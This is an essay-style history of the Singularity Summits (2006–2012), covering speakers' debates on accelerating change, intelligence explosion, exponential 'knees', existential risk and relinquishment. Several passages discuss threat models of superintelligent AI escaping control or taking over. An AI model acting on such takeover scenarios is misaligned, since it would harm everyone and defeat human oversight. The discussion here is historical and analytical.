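# The Singularity Summits, 2006–2012: debates on stage about machine superintelligence

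## What the Singularity Summits were

The Singularity Summit was an annual public conference, held from 2006 to 2012, about machines more intelligent than people. The first was at Stanford University, and later ones were in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Futurists, AI researchers, philosophers, investors and sceptics spoke, mostly in talks followed by questions. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, organised the summits. After attending the second one, the science journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) wrote in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that any artificial intelligence smarter than people would be friendly to them.

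In the broadest sense, the Singularity is the point or period when machines or enhanced people become more intelligent than today's humans. Speakers at the summits meant different things by the term, so two of them could seem to disagree when they were defending separate claims.

### Three schools of thought

At the 2007 summit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Institute and its best-known researcher, sorted these meanings into three schools. Bailey's report summarizes the talk. Yudkowsky (2007) is a fuller written version, a blog post that MIRI (2007) dates to 30 September, three weeks after the event. It assigns each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

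The first school is accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have lived through so far. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is the leading advocate. Bailey noted that in Kurzweil's version, people add so much computer intelligence to themselves that they become the superintelligent beings, rather than machines taking over the world.

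The event horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. It is associated with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first printed piece on the Singularity appeared in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He made the full case ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He listed four ways this could happen: computers could "awake", large networks could do so together with their users, people could merge closely with their machines, or biologists could improve the brain itself. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or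 after 2030.

Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, as an "opaque wall" across the future. Yudkowsky credits him with coining the word, but Vinge's essay quotes an earlier use by the mathematician Stan Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, but he took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, only faster.

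In Yudkowsky's summary, the school's core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything humans have built. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do. His example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But the analogy doesn't fully support the strong claim, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still quite safely bet that it will win.

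The oldest of the three arguments is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he believed that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one (quoted at organism.earth). Vinge admired the argument but thought Good had stopped short of its worst consequence.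 He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Yudkowsky, who counted himself in Good's school, expressed the argument as a condition. The school's core claim is that better minds build better minds, in a positive feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, the chain would yield about ten improvements in all and die out. Above one, it would continue until it reached physical limits. Yudkowsky expected the process to run at the speed of transistors, and said on stage that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

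The three schools, he told the audience, "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other". Computer hardware, for example, could improve exponentially for decades without anyone working out how to make it think. Vinge described a world of very powerful machines in which nothing ever wakes up, though he expected progress to stall there because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. An intelligence explosion could start from a single insight in a stagnant field, without any earlier acceleration. A mind much smarter than ours would make the future hard to predict even if it never improved itself.

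The strong claims, however, conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The event horizon school would have to object that nobody can predict what such minds will do, and the intelligence explosion school that they would push progress off the old curve. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". Worse, he said, some readers of newspaper articles came away with none of them and invented a fourth, in which crazy nerds await some unspecified huge event.

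### The Stanford symposium of 2000

Six years before the first summit, several of the same people debated much the same subject at Stanford, in a symposium on 1 April 2000 titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised and moderated it. His reasons appear in the announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had each published a book in 1999 arguing that computers would surpass people intellectually, and even spiritually, in the coming century. According to the announcement, their scenarios were "surrealistic" and often shocking, but the books were not the works of crackpots and deserved a serious hearing.

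Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, along with John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, and Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had just published an article in *Wired* arguing that people should give up some technologies, including AI and nanotechnology, because they were too dangerous to pursue, a proposal known as relinquishment. The panellists included the astronomer Frank Drake and the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly. "The question was serious," Kelly wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, which answers the question in its title by examining one word at a time, starting with the last.

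The transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, on organism.earth, records Moravec's reply to Joy. He said that the knowledge of how to make dynamite in a sense reproduces itself, spreading from person to person through books, yet societies have evolved defences, much as organisms evolved immune systems after pathogens appeared. If someone released an engineered disease, he argued, a thousand times as many people as had created it would work against it. He put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because they require no special materials, small groups can develop them, and each small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993, reasoning that a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Neither argument shows that the defences would arrive in time, and Moravec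 allowed that there might be considerable damage first.

His own forecast was based on progress in robotics. He estimated that a computer running a billion instructions per second was about equal to a guppy. He expected the first generation of useful household robots to be at the level of a lizard. The second would be at the level of a mouse and able to learn from experience, the third would be able to rehearse its actions in simulation, and the fourth would be able to reason. He expected all four within thirty or forty years. Kurzweil preferred to reach machine reasoning by reverse-engineering the brain.

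The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years". Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation, was hardly neutral, since one of its own people, Ralph Merkle, had been on the panel.

### How the summits began

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, an interdisciplinary degree programme on people and computers, was one of the sponsors in 2000 and the host in 2006. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006) contains the press release, which announced a free one-day event and named six co-sponsors: the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the Stanford Transhumanist Association (a student group interested in using technology to extend human abilities), the hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and a design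 studio called MINE.

Who was in charge is less clear. When the life-extension blog Fight Aging! described the Institute as the principal driving force, the Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, replied that this was only partly accurate. In a correction published in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, he wrote that the summit "isn't an SIAI event" (SIAI being the Institute) but a Stanford one, with the Institute as a co-sponsor. Sixteen months later, the press release for the second summit, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), quoted him as saying "I have created the summit". By then the Institute was running the event on its own.

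The lists of founders also differ. The release in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) lists Emerson, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page and The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) list MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel. Neither version includes Stanford. The two versions probably describe the same arrangement, with Emerson doing the work on the Institute's behalf.

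In 2007 Emerson said publicly that the Institute wanted the Summits to raise awareness, because only a small group of scientists knew the central issues and there was a "crucial window" in which to influence how advanced AI turned out. He had been more specific in the comments under the Fight Aging! post. The Institute hoped to hire gifted researchers to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible, meaning AI whose goals stay good for people even as it improves itself, and for that it needed money, contacts and legitimacy. One reader, Kip Werking, thought this was hard to reconcile with the mission still stated on the Institute's website, "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". He asked why the Institute would hurry the Singularity, rather than work to delay it, if it was likely to be a disaster. Emerson replied that parts of the site were four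 or five years out of date, that he was not confident of a good outcome, and that someone would probably build a self-improving machine some day whether or not the Institute did anything. Werking accepted that last premise but still saw, with some justification, a "curious tension" between the pessimism and the activism.

Thiel supplied money and standing. He had cofounded PayPal, ran Clarium and was the first investor in Facebook. According to Emerson, he became involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. He moderated the 2006 meeting with Emerson and was master of ceremonies in 2007. There he called AI a much-misused term with a long record of disappointments and said that people who saw nothing important going on were "living in a fantasy". In 2008 he and other donors promised two dollars for every dollar of registrations.

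Kurzweil was on the programme every year. Yudkowsky spoke at five of the seven summits, usually about how to make a superintelligent machine safe. Ben Goertzel spoke each year from 2007 to 2010. He was the Institute's director of research in 2007 and the founder of Novamente, a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and solve as wide a range of problems as people can. Michael Vassar, president of the Institute by 2009, opened that year's summit and took one side of a formal debate in 2011.

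### The seven meetings

The summit first left the Bay Area in 2009, for a two-day meeting at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York (Singularity Institute, 2009). It returned to San Francisco in 2010 (*Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco*, 2010), went back to New York in 2011 (The Kurzweil Library, *Singularity Summit 2011*, 2011), and held its last meeting in San Francisco in 2012 (Boing Boing, *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14*, 2012).

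| Date | City and venue | Main exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford, Memorial Auditorium | Kurzweil's forecast, with Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben among the doubters |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco, Palace of Fine Arts | The roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's Peter Norvig and Kurzweil on sudden or gradual change |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose, Montgomery Theater | Kurzweil and the science writer John Horgan debate the Singularity |
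| 3–4 October 2009 | New York, 92nd Street Y | The philosopher David Chalmers and Kurzweil on containing a superintelligence |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco, Hyatt Regency | The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray debate emulating living systems; a panel on general intelligence |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York, 92nd Street Y | The economist Tyler Cowen and Vassar debate whether progress has stalled |
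| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco, Nob Hill Masonic Center | Talks on whether anyone can forecast AI |

Of the roughly 150 sessions on record, only three were called debates: Kurzweil against Horgan in 2008, Sejnowski against Bray in 2010 and Cowen against Vassar in 2011. MIRI's page omits the 2010 debate, which appears only in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, which gives its question as whether we will "soon realistically emulate biological systems". Cowen announced his debate on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Singularity Summit* (2011), and gave its topic as "TGS", short for *The Great Stagnation*, his book on slowing growth.

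Panels were more common. In 2007, groups of speakers returned together after their talks for several panels, and in 2009 there were panels on venture capital and the scientific method. The 2010 panel on narrow and general intelligence included Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who would soon be a founder of the AI company DeepMind. A panel has no fixed sides, and a sharp disagreement may last only a minute or two and center on a question from the audience.

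Much of the debate took place across separate talks, as speakers responded to one another. In 2006 Hofstadter spoke directly after Kurzweil, and Kurzweil returned at the end of the day with a "follow up". In 2007 Kurzweil answered Norvig's doubts about acceleration by video link, and in 2009 he gave a talk titled "Critics of the singularity". Speakers chose which objections to take up in these exchanges, so the fact that an argument went unanswered on the day does not necessarily mean it was persuasive. MIRI's page links to audio of most sessions but to transcripts of far fewer, and for some exchanges the best evidence is a reporter's notes.

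## 2006: Kurzweil's forecast and its critics at Stanford

The first summit lasted one day, Saturday 13 May 2006. Kurzweil opened it with a keynote called "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" A takeoff is the passage from human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it, hard if it is sudden and soft if it is gradual. The press release that Yudkowsky circulated a month before the summit listed a question for most of the speakers. Hofstadter's was how likely it was that a vast network of superminds would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. If the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* follows the running order, eight speakers came between his talk and McKibben's.

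### Kurzweil's keynote

In the same release Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge exchanging typed messages with one could not tell it from a person. He also predicted that our civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. On stage he added some nearer dates. According to live blog extracts in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, he expected a $1,000 personal computer to have the power of a human brain by 2020. He also expected that by the late 2020s artificial blood cells would let people sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour, and that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year.

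Dick Lepre, who attended and wrote about the day for Daily Kos the following week, summarized the argument as three trends. Brain scanners would improve until scientists understood the brain's mechanisms, in about twenty years. Chips would keep getting faster at the pace of Moore's law, and AI theory and software would keep advancing. Together these trends would produce a computer that thinks as well as a person and much faster.

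Lepre noticed that even people who accepted the thesis tended to want a slower timetable. Kurzweil answered them with the example of the Human Genome Project. Its planners had allowed fifteen years, and halfway through it was 1% complete, but the remaining 99% took only about five more years. Lepre warned that he might have the numbers slightly wrong. The arithmetic is sound, because anything that doubles every year grows from 1% to 100% in less than seven years, so such a project looks hopeless until shortly before the end.

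The genome example fits DNA better than AI, though, because everybody knew what a finished genome would be and could count how much was left. In 2006 nobody knew what fraction of the work toward a thinking machine was done. Yearly doubling would finish the job in seven years if the field was at 1%, but in twenty if it was at a millionth.

Kurzweil explained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people expect no more change than they are used to because a short stretch of an exponential curve is nearly a straight line.

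Kurzweil expected a soft takeoff, since with smooth growth no particular day would separate the old world from the new. In the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, he said that human-level AI in 2029 would not itself be the Singularity, only the means by which technology kept growing. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s, roughly fifteen years later. In the meantime people would be merging with their machines until, according to one live report, no clear distinction remained between the two. A merger is an answer to the press release's question of how humans would stay in control, since they would be part of whatever was in control.

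The merger, however, does not follow from the smooth curve, because it also needs medicine and nanotechnology to keep up with computing. Kurzweil's forecasts for those fields have held up worst. In 2021, fifteen years after the keynote, life expectancy in the United States fell for the second year running. His date for human-level machines has held up much better, and he still gave 2029 in the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded many years later. If machines reach human level on his schedule but the means of merging with them arrive decades late, people will face those machines without having merged with them, which is the situation that most worried the other speakers.

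### Hofstadter's answer

Hofstadter called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The Psybertron blog post *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* summarises it from the recording. Hofstadter doubted the short timescales and the promise of immortality, and he thought that talk of time travel and hockey-stick curves made the whole idea less credible. But he also worried that mainstream scientists weren't taking the core ideas seriously enough to look for good arguments against them.

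Hofstadter also criticized Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, a process technically called whole brain emulation. The investor Steve Jurvetson, another participant, wrote in *Short Attention Span Theater* that Hofstadter used his own cartoons to refute the prediction. The post is evidence that Hofstadter rejected the prediction, but it does not describe the cartoons and so gives little indication of his reasons. Jurvetson seemed fairly relaxed about the prospect, remarking that regulators would insist on animal trials, so the first hyperintelligence might be a bonobo.

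At least one listener found the complaint about scientists the most useful part. That listener's account, Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, agrees with Hofstadter that the discussion needs to be much more rigorous, and finds little science in the ideas so far. It still rates Kurzweil as probably the most rigorous speaker on the programme apart from the roboticist Sebastian Thrun.

The profession did pay Kurzweil some attention. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he gave an invited speech to a gathering of leading AI researchers that July on why he was confident that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. But Hofstadter wanted somebody to check the argument and say where, if anywhere, it failed.

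Thrun provided the day's only hard evidence of how fast AI was moving. He led the Stanford team whose driverless car, Stanley, had won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005. According to Lepre, the cars drove about 132 miles of dirt road, and the teams received the route only two hours beforehand. Thrun said his team loaded the map in thirty seconds. A year earlier, no car had covered even a tenth of the course. This improvement supported Kurzweil's view that progress was rapid. But the next contest was to be on city streets, and more than a decade passed before members of the public could hail a car there with nobody at the wheel. That delay gives some support to Hofstadter's doubts about timescales.

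### Does an exponential curve have a knee?

Hofstadter's best-remembered point was that an exponential curve has no knee. He was replying to Kurzweil, who had written in *The Singularity Is Near* that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first, "but beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". The evidence that Hofstadter made this point is thin but consistent. It comes from two commenters in a Hacker News thread that the user msg (2008) opened with a link to *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*. One, who had been in the audience, recalled the argument that you can put the knee anywhere by rescaling the axes. The other remembered the same passage from a video.

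A blog post, *singularity is near* (2005), had quoted the sentence about the knee and made the same objection eight months before Hofstadter.

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, for example, reaches 2^*t* after *t* years. On a square chart of its growth, the bend can be defined as the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees on the page.

| Last year on the chart | Top of the vertical axis | Where the bend appears | Height of the curve at year 10 |
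|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about year 7 | the top of the chart |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about year 16 | 0.1% of the way up |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about year 26 | 0.0001% of the way up |

Year 10 is at the top of a steep climb on the first chart and near the bottom of the second, though the quantity is the same. It grows by a factor of 1,024 every ten years, so shifting the window by ten years changes only the numbers on the vertical axis. Whenever someone draws the chart, the curve will appear to have bent a few years earlier, and the explosion will appear to have just begun.

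Two people in the Hacker News thread tried to defend the idea of a knee. One put it where the slope reaches 1. For 2^*t*, this happens after about half a year if you count in single units, but after ten and a half years if you count in thousands. The other suggested choosing units that mean something to you and keeping the knee that results. That is reasonable, but the meaning then comes from the units, not the curve.

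Kurzweil had already given a version of this second answer ten days before the summit. Kevin Kelly, from the 2000 panel, argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that anyone on an exponential curve will see a singularity just ahead. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have seen one in 1800 if he had drawn the graph. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity is not a discrete event, but he argued that the consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year and then to 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 20 million and then to 40 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic chart but changed the world.

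So Hofstadter was right about the curve, and Kurzweil should have dropped the word. His forecast loses little, because it needs only a level of computing power at which machines start to matter in a new way and a date when the curve reaches that level, not a bend. Kurzweil could also be quite wrong about the level. His estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain covered a hundredfold range, but at one doubling a year, an error that large moves the date by less than seven years.

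The rate of doubling matters much more. Over twenty-five years, a doubling every ten months multiplies computing power by about a billion, and a doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about a hundred thousand. The forecast also depends on the curve continuing. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential is really a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, or something similar. Early on, a sigmoid is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. It does have a true bend, at the point where growth starts to slow. Kurzweil accepted in his reply to Kelly that you can extend the line only if new technologies are ready to carry it further. Whether they would be was an engineering question, and nobody could settle it by redrawing the curve.

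A faster computer is also not necessarily a cleverer one, which is why Kurzweil's forecast depended on reverse-engineering the brain as well.

### What Hofstadter has said since

Hofstadter was harsher about Kurzweil in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), saying that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality and that this clouded his scientific objectivity. A commenter on Hacker News replied that fearing death seemed perfectly rational. Kurzweil's motives don't determine whether his forecast is correct. Hofstadter also said that if Kurzweil's ideas came true they would mean the end of human life, and that he preferred a world "where computers are still very very stupid".

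In 2023 Hofstadter changed his mind about the timescales. By then language models, programs trained to predict text, could hold a conversation on almost any subject. He said in an interview that he had always thought machines that could rival the human mind were too far off to worry about. Then machines had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess to Go to translation. He described some of his core beliefs as collapsing, and said that he expected machines to eclipse people soon and thought about it nearly every day.

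This brought him much closer to Kurzweil on when it would happen, but they still disagreed about whether to look forward to it. His dread in 2023 was consistent with what he had said in 2008. He did not withdraw the mathematical point about the knee, and had no reason to. But he no longer held the doubts about timescales that had been a large part of the case against Kurzweil in 2006.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and More on what could go wrong

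Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, spoke after Hofstadter. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) has the text of his talk. He began by grading risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car affects one person, who recovers. The loss of a beetle species is permanent, but nobody notices. An existential risk is at the far end of both scales. Bostrom defined it as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, such as under a repressive worldwide regime.

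He thought that most of the danger came from human activity. Humanity had already survived hundreds of thousands of years of earthquakes and meteors, so these probably wouldn't wipe it out in the next century. A rough calculation supports him. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given century, the odds of surviving a thousand centuries would be about 1 in 23,000. This inference needs some care, since only survivors can make it, and it doesn't extend to new technologies, which humanity has no such record of surviving.

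Bostrom listed a "badly programmed superintelligence" among the sudden disasters. He said this was easier to picture in a rapid takeoff but could also be a threat in a softer one. Kurzweil's gradual scenario therefore did not guarantee safety. Bostrom also mentioned a subtler possibility, that a single uploaded human mind might repeatedly enhance itself and take over. That would preserve one small element of humanity, he said, when "it should have been all of us rather than just one".

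The numbers were the weakest part of Bostrom's talk, as he more or less said himself. He quoted the philosopher John Leslie's risk estimate of 30% over five hundred years, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% over a hundred, and his own 25%, and admitted that all were "grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He also pointed out that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He still called the estimates a consensus, but if the danger is spread evenly, Leslie's comes to about 7% a century, a seventh of Rees's. Bostrom's argument doesn't really depend on these numbers, because he thought even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention when the whole future was at stake.

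He suspected that people neglect such risks because their concern doesn't grow with the size of the loss. In one experiment, people would pay on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Bostrom said that nobody really knew what to do, and that some ideas that sounded good would make things worse. He suggested more research, including on Friendly AI.

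In his talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky explained why a machine might become superintelligent. Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007) summarises the talk and quotes a passage. Yudkowsky thought that people underrate intelligence because they compare themselves only with one another. On a scale that starts with the simplest animals, there is almost no difference between a dull person and a brilliant one, and the difference between humans and mice transformed the world. He then described Good's intelligence explosion, set off by an AI with access to its own source code, and told the audience that their generation was responsible for shaping it.

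A year later, in a five-minute version of the argument, Yudkowsky compared the process to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way as soon as it tilts. If he was right, the decisive choices would come before the process began, whereas Kurzweil's account gave people years to notice a mistake and correct it.

Kelly objected to this in his essay as well. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant, he wrote, but it isn't smart enough to make a mind smarter than its own. We assume that humans are, without having shown it. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees fall just short of what a species needs to create technology. Only a few small genetic changes separate them from us, he said, such as a larger cortex and a thumb that can manipulate things properly, and people had already begun to model regions of the brain. This explains why chimpanzees fail, but it doesn't prove that humans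 will succeed, let alone that each new machine could take the next step as easily as the last, as Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires.

According to the press release, Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of transhumanism, asked in "Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?" whether our emotional, social and ethical intelligence would keep up with our expanding cognitive abilities. The question was mainly about enhanced people, and it applied directly to the merger with machines that Kurzweil forecast. If people can multiply their reasoning without becoming kinder or more prudent, merging with machines would keep humans in control but would not make the result safe.

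More and Yudkowsky were still arguing in January 2026, when they debated online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reviewed the debate from an openly pro-AI position. More emphasised the danger of not building advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI might help. Yudkowsky had given up on Friendly AI as a project. He argued that nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's systems and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone.

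### McKibben's case for stopping, and Kurzweil's replies

McKibben addressed the hall from Maine through Teleportec, which displayed him life-size in three dimensions. In his book *Enough* (2003) he had urged societies to stop short of engineering their children's genes and building machines to outthink them. According to a live blogger quoted by Fight Aging!, McKibben said in his talk, "Being good enough", that we should aim to live rather than to live forever. He added that people were less happy than they had been fifty years earlier, and that enthusiasts for technology always answered that more is better. The blogger, who knew many of these enthusiasts, called this a straw man and accused McKibben of confusing correlation with cause.

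McKibben's objection would apply even if the technologies worked perfectly and nobody misused them. Joy's, by contrast, was about danger, and that concern had led him in 2000 to point to arms-control treaties, with their inspections, as a model.

Kurzweil had debated Joy more than once, including in a discussion recorded for the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001). He had three objections to relinquishment, and the clearest report of them comes from the 2009 summit, where he repeated them in a talk drawn mostly from his 2005 book. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he said that giving up these technologies would deprive people of great benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce it, and that it would drive the work underground. The magazine's reporter thought he was answering common misconceptions and not responding to his smartest critics.

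The argument from lost benefits is strong in medicine, and More's argument about ageing adds a time limit to it. It is weaker against Joy, who proposed giving up only some technologies, and against anyone who wants a delay, which would postpone most of the benefits but not cancel them. Bostrom's reasoning also counts against it, because losing a finite benefit for a few decades matters far less than losing the whole future. McKibben would deny that some of the benefits are benefits. If fifty years of growth have left people no happier, he can fairly ask why they should want fifty more, though the question has little force for someone with a fatal disease.

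The claim about totalitarianism is too sweeping. More than a hundred governments have renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention without becoming police states. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous hidden programme, which illustrates Kurzweil's warning about secret work. How well a ban works depends on how easy the forbidden activity is to hide. Moravec's picture of small groups working with ordinary materials still fits much of biology, but it fits the largest AI systems poorly, because their developers need vast numbers of specialised chips in data centres visible from the air.

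Yudkowsky's proposal in the 2026 debate relies on this. He called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be willing to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply, and he would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even if the result was a conventional war. The treaty would not require governments to watch their citizens' every move, but Kurzweil was right that enforcement would be ugly. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and a "technological immune system", which is almost exactly what Moravec had recommended in 2000.

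Some people now look for a middle course. In a debate Liron Shapira published about banning superintelligence, the physicist Max Tegmark, who spoke at the 2011 summit, argued that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. The policy analyst Dean Ball didn't rule out some kind of regulator but doubted that a new regime would work smoothly and without side effects. Neither asked people to be content with what they already have, as McKibben had in 2006.

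## 2007: Brooks, Norvig and Kurzweil on sudden or gradual change

The second summit opened on Saturday 8 September 2007 with a keynote by Rodney Brooks, who came from outside the Institute's circle. He was a professor of robotics at MIT and a cofounder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His talk was called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), a post on a science-fiction blog, transcribes parts of it, and three people in the audience published notes.

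### The balloon and the 747

Brooks asked the audience to think of the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloon drift over their city in 1783. Corwin (2007) recalled in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that Brooks's point was that those spectators had no grounds for speculating about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks thought Hollywood encouraged the same mistake about AI, because a film adds one thing to the world and leaves everything else as it is. He said everything else would have changed too by the time a general AI appeared, and noted that he had said "when", not "if".

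The comparison is a good argument against detailed predictions, but it doesn't show that every early question is misguided. Benjamin Franklin, who saw the Paris balloons, wrote within months that five thousand of them could land ten thousand soldiers before any prince could stop them. He was right about the danger of invasion from the air, though wrong that balloons would carry the soldiers.

Brooks then described several ways that AI might arrive. One was by accident, which he thought about as likely as building a 747 by accident in your back yard. In others, AI grew out of household robots that look after people, or out of brain implants descended from today's cochlear implants. He also suggested that people might not be clever enough to build a general AI. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (Orban, 2007) reports that he imagined somebody on Tau Ceti, a nearby star, laughing at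 us as chipmunks not quite smart enough to build one. Corwin instead remembered Brooks saying that people would seem like chipmunks to an AI.

Brooks's main theme was that people would change along with their machines. "We and our world won't be us anymore," he said, according to a press report reprinted in the blog post *I think I saw this movie* (2007).

Most of this is compatible with an intelligence explosion. The 747 argument counts against machines that become intelligent by accident, one of the routes Vinge had listed, but Good and Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that people build on purpose. If people aren't clever enough to build it, the explosion never starts, though Good could still be right about what would happen if they were. An explosion could also begin in a world already full of implants and robots.

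Brooks and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about order and speed. Brooks's argument required people to change first, so that there might be no clear line between people and machines when general AI arrived. Yudkowsky thought a single insight could set off the process at any time, before people had changed. The keynote's comforting conclusion depends on implants arriving before AI, but nobody who took notes recorded a reason to expect that.

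Brooks did not object to exponential curves. According to Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, he proposed a rule for how many gigabytes a $400 iPod would hold: 10 × 2^(year − 2003). On that basis, it would hold the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020. The rule gives 160 gigabytes for 2007, the capacity of the largest iPod Apple announced that week, and more than a million for 2020. Engineers could have kept the curve going for longer, but Apple never sold an iPod with more than 256 gigabytes, largely because people started streaming music and films instead of carrying them around.

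### Military robots

Brooks had also said that a thousand of iRobot's PackBots were in the field with American forces, and that none had carried a machine gun. A rival company's robot, the Talon, had carried a weapon controlled by a person. Brooks thought it was time to decide when robots might choose their own targets, and to write the answer into the Geneva Conventions.

A questioner responded that the government Brooks had worked for was apparently not one of them, and asked whether it was a good idea to develop AI in robots for the United States. Brooks replied that this was "in a sense nothing to do with AI" and that scientists had faced the question since Leonardo da Vinci, whose patrons paid him for military work. He said scientists had a responsibility to worry about controls, and that the Geneva Conventions had worked well against biological weapons. He added that governments change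 and that people can change them. goatchurch called this backpedalling and attributed it to Brooks's income.

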